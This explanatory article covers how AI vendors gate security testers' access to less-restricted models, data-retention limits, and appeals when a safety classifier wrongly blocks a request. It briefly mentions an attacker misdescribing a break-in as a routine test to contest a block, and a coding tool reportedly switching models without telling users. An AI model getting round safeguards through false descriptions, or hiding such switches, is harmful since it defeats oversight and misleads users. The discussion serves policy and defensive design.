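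OpenAI offers individuals less access to its best models. A person approved for Blue gets fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone without Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

Small testing companies can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but they may need more paperwork than a well-known firm. One recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability is enough. A firm with neither needs to have been registered for at least a year and to have public information about its services. It also needs two testers with security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A consultant who works alone or a firm less than a year old can therefore qualify only with an accreditation or a credit.

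The application itself can reveal private information. A penetration-test report may describe weaknesses in a client's systems, and someone who recognises the product can identify the client even if the name is redacted. A reference from a client would usually be safer.

Even an approved firm has to apply again before using its access for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, and as of early December it doesn't accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use and refers companies that want to serve customers to a partner programme. A bank that uses its own testers may therefore need only one approval, while an outside testing firm may need two.

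ZDR is also easier for large companies to get. Anthropic limits it to eligible business products (Anthropic) and refers enterprise API customers with questions to its sales team (Anthropic). An independent researcher on a personal Pro or Max plan can get verified access but not ZDR. Customer-held monitoring doesn't solve this yet, because Anthropic is offering it to eligible customers in phases, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

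There is a reasonable argument for treating large companies differently, because a bank is easier for a vendor to investigate than a stranger is, and has more to lose if it breaks the rules. But a customer's size is a poor guide to how sensitive its code is. A researcher who has found a flaw in widely used software may hold a more dangerous secret than most banks' developers do, yet the current rules give the researcher weaker privacy.

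### Appeals when the vendor can't see the code

A developer who is mistakenly blocked on Claude can edit the message and try again, or apply for verification (Anthropic). Anthropic aims to decide Defense tier applications within two days and Red Team tier applications within two weeks, although demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Even two days may be too long for a developer fixing an urgent security flaw.

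Retrying in the same conversation may not help, because the assistant resends the text that triggered the flag. Anthropic warns that returning to Fable can cause another block if the original request is still in the conversation.

Developers also need to know when a request has been blocked. Anthropic promised at Fable 5's launch to tell users whenever another model took over, but Hyrax reports that Claude Code at first switched models without telling them. Some developers may therefore have blamed Fable for answers that came from Opus.

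OpenAI asks approved customers who dispute a block to send the exact error message, the time, the request ID if they have it, and "a brief redacted description of the task". Customers don't have to reveal their code. But if OpenAI has kept no text, its staff can't check whether the description is accurate, and an attacker could describe a break-in as a routine test.

Sometimes the customer can reproduce the mistake with harmless text. Famulare's "hello" was convincing because anyone could see the word was innocent, and it pointed to the fixed instructions as the cause. A developer could replace private code with an invented program of the same kind and show that the classifier flags it too. This works for mistakes caused by a word, a file format or the tool's own instructions, but it doesn't help an authorised tester whose real exploit the classifier identified correctly.

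For other disputes, the vendor could keep a separate hash of each message and file in a flagged request. If the classifier also recorded which item triggered the flag, the customer could send only that item to a reviewer, and the vendor could check it against the stored hash. The reviewer might then read 2,000 tokens instead of 68,000. The customer would need its own copy of the session, so it should save the transcript as soon as an alert arrives.

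Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one reason for its 30-day retention rule, since stored traffic can help it find them. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another approach. The company rewrote its classifier's rules with advice from experts, created new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement doesn't mention using customers' conversations. Security firms could help with similar retraining by contributing invented examples of their work.

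When the dispute is about whether a tester had permission, a signed authorisation from the owner of the tested system, stating the dates and systems it covers, is better evidence than the code. Even the full transcript may not settle the question. The vendor can confirm the authorisation with the owner and compare the dates with its own metadata. The owner would learn that the tester used an AI tool, and the vendor would learn who the tester's client is, but neither the vendor nor its reviewers would have to read the exploit.
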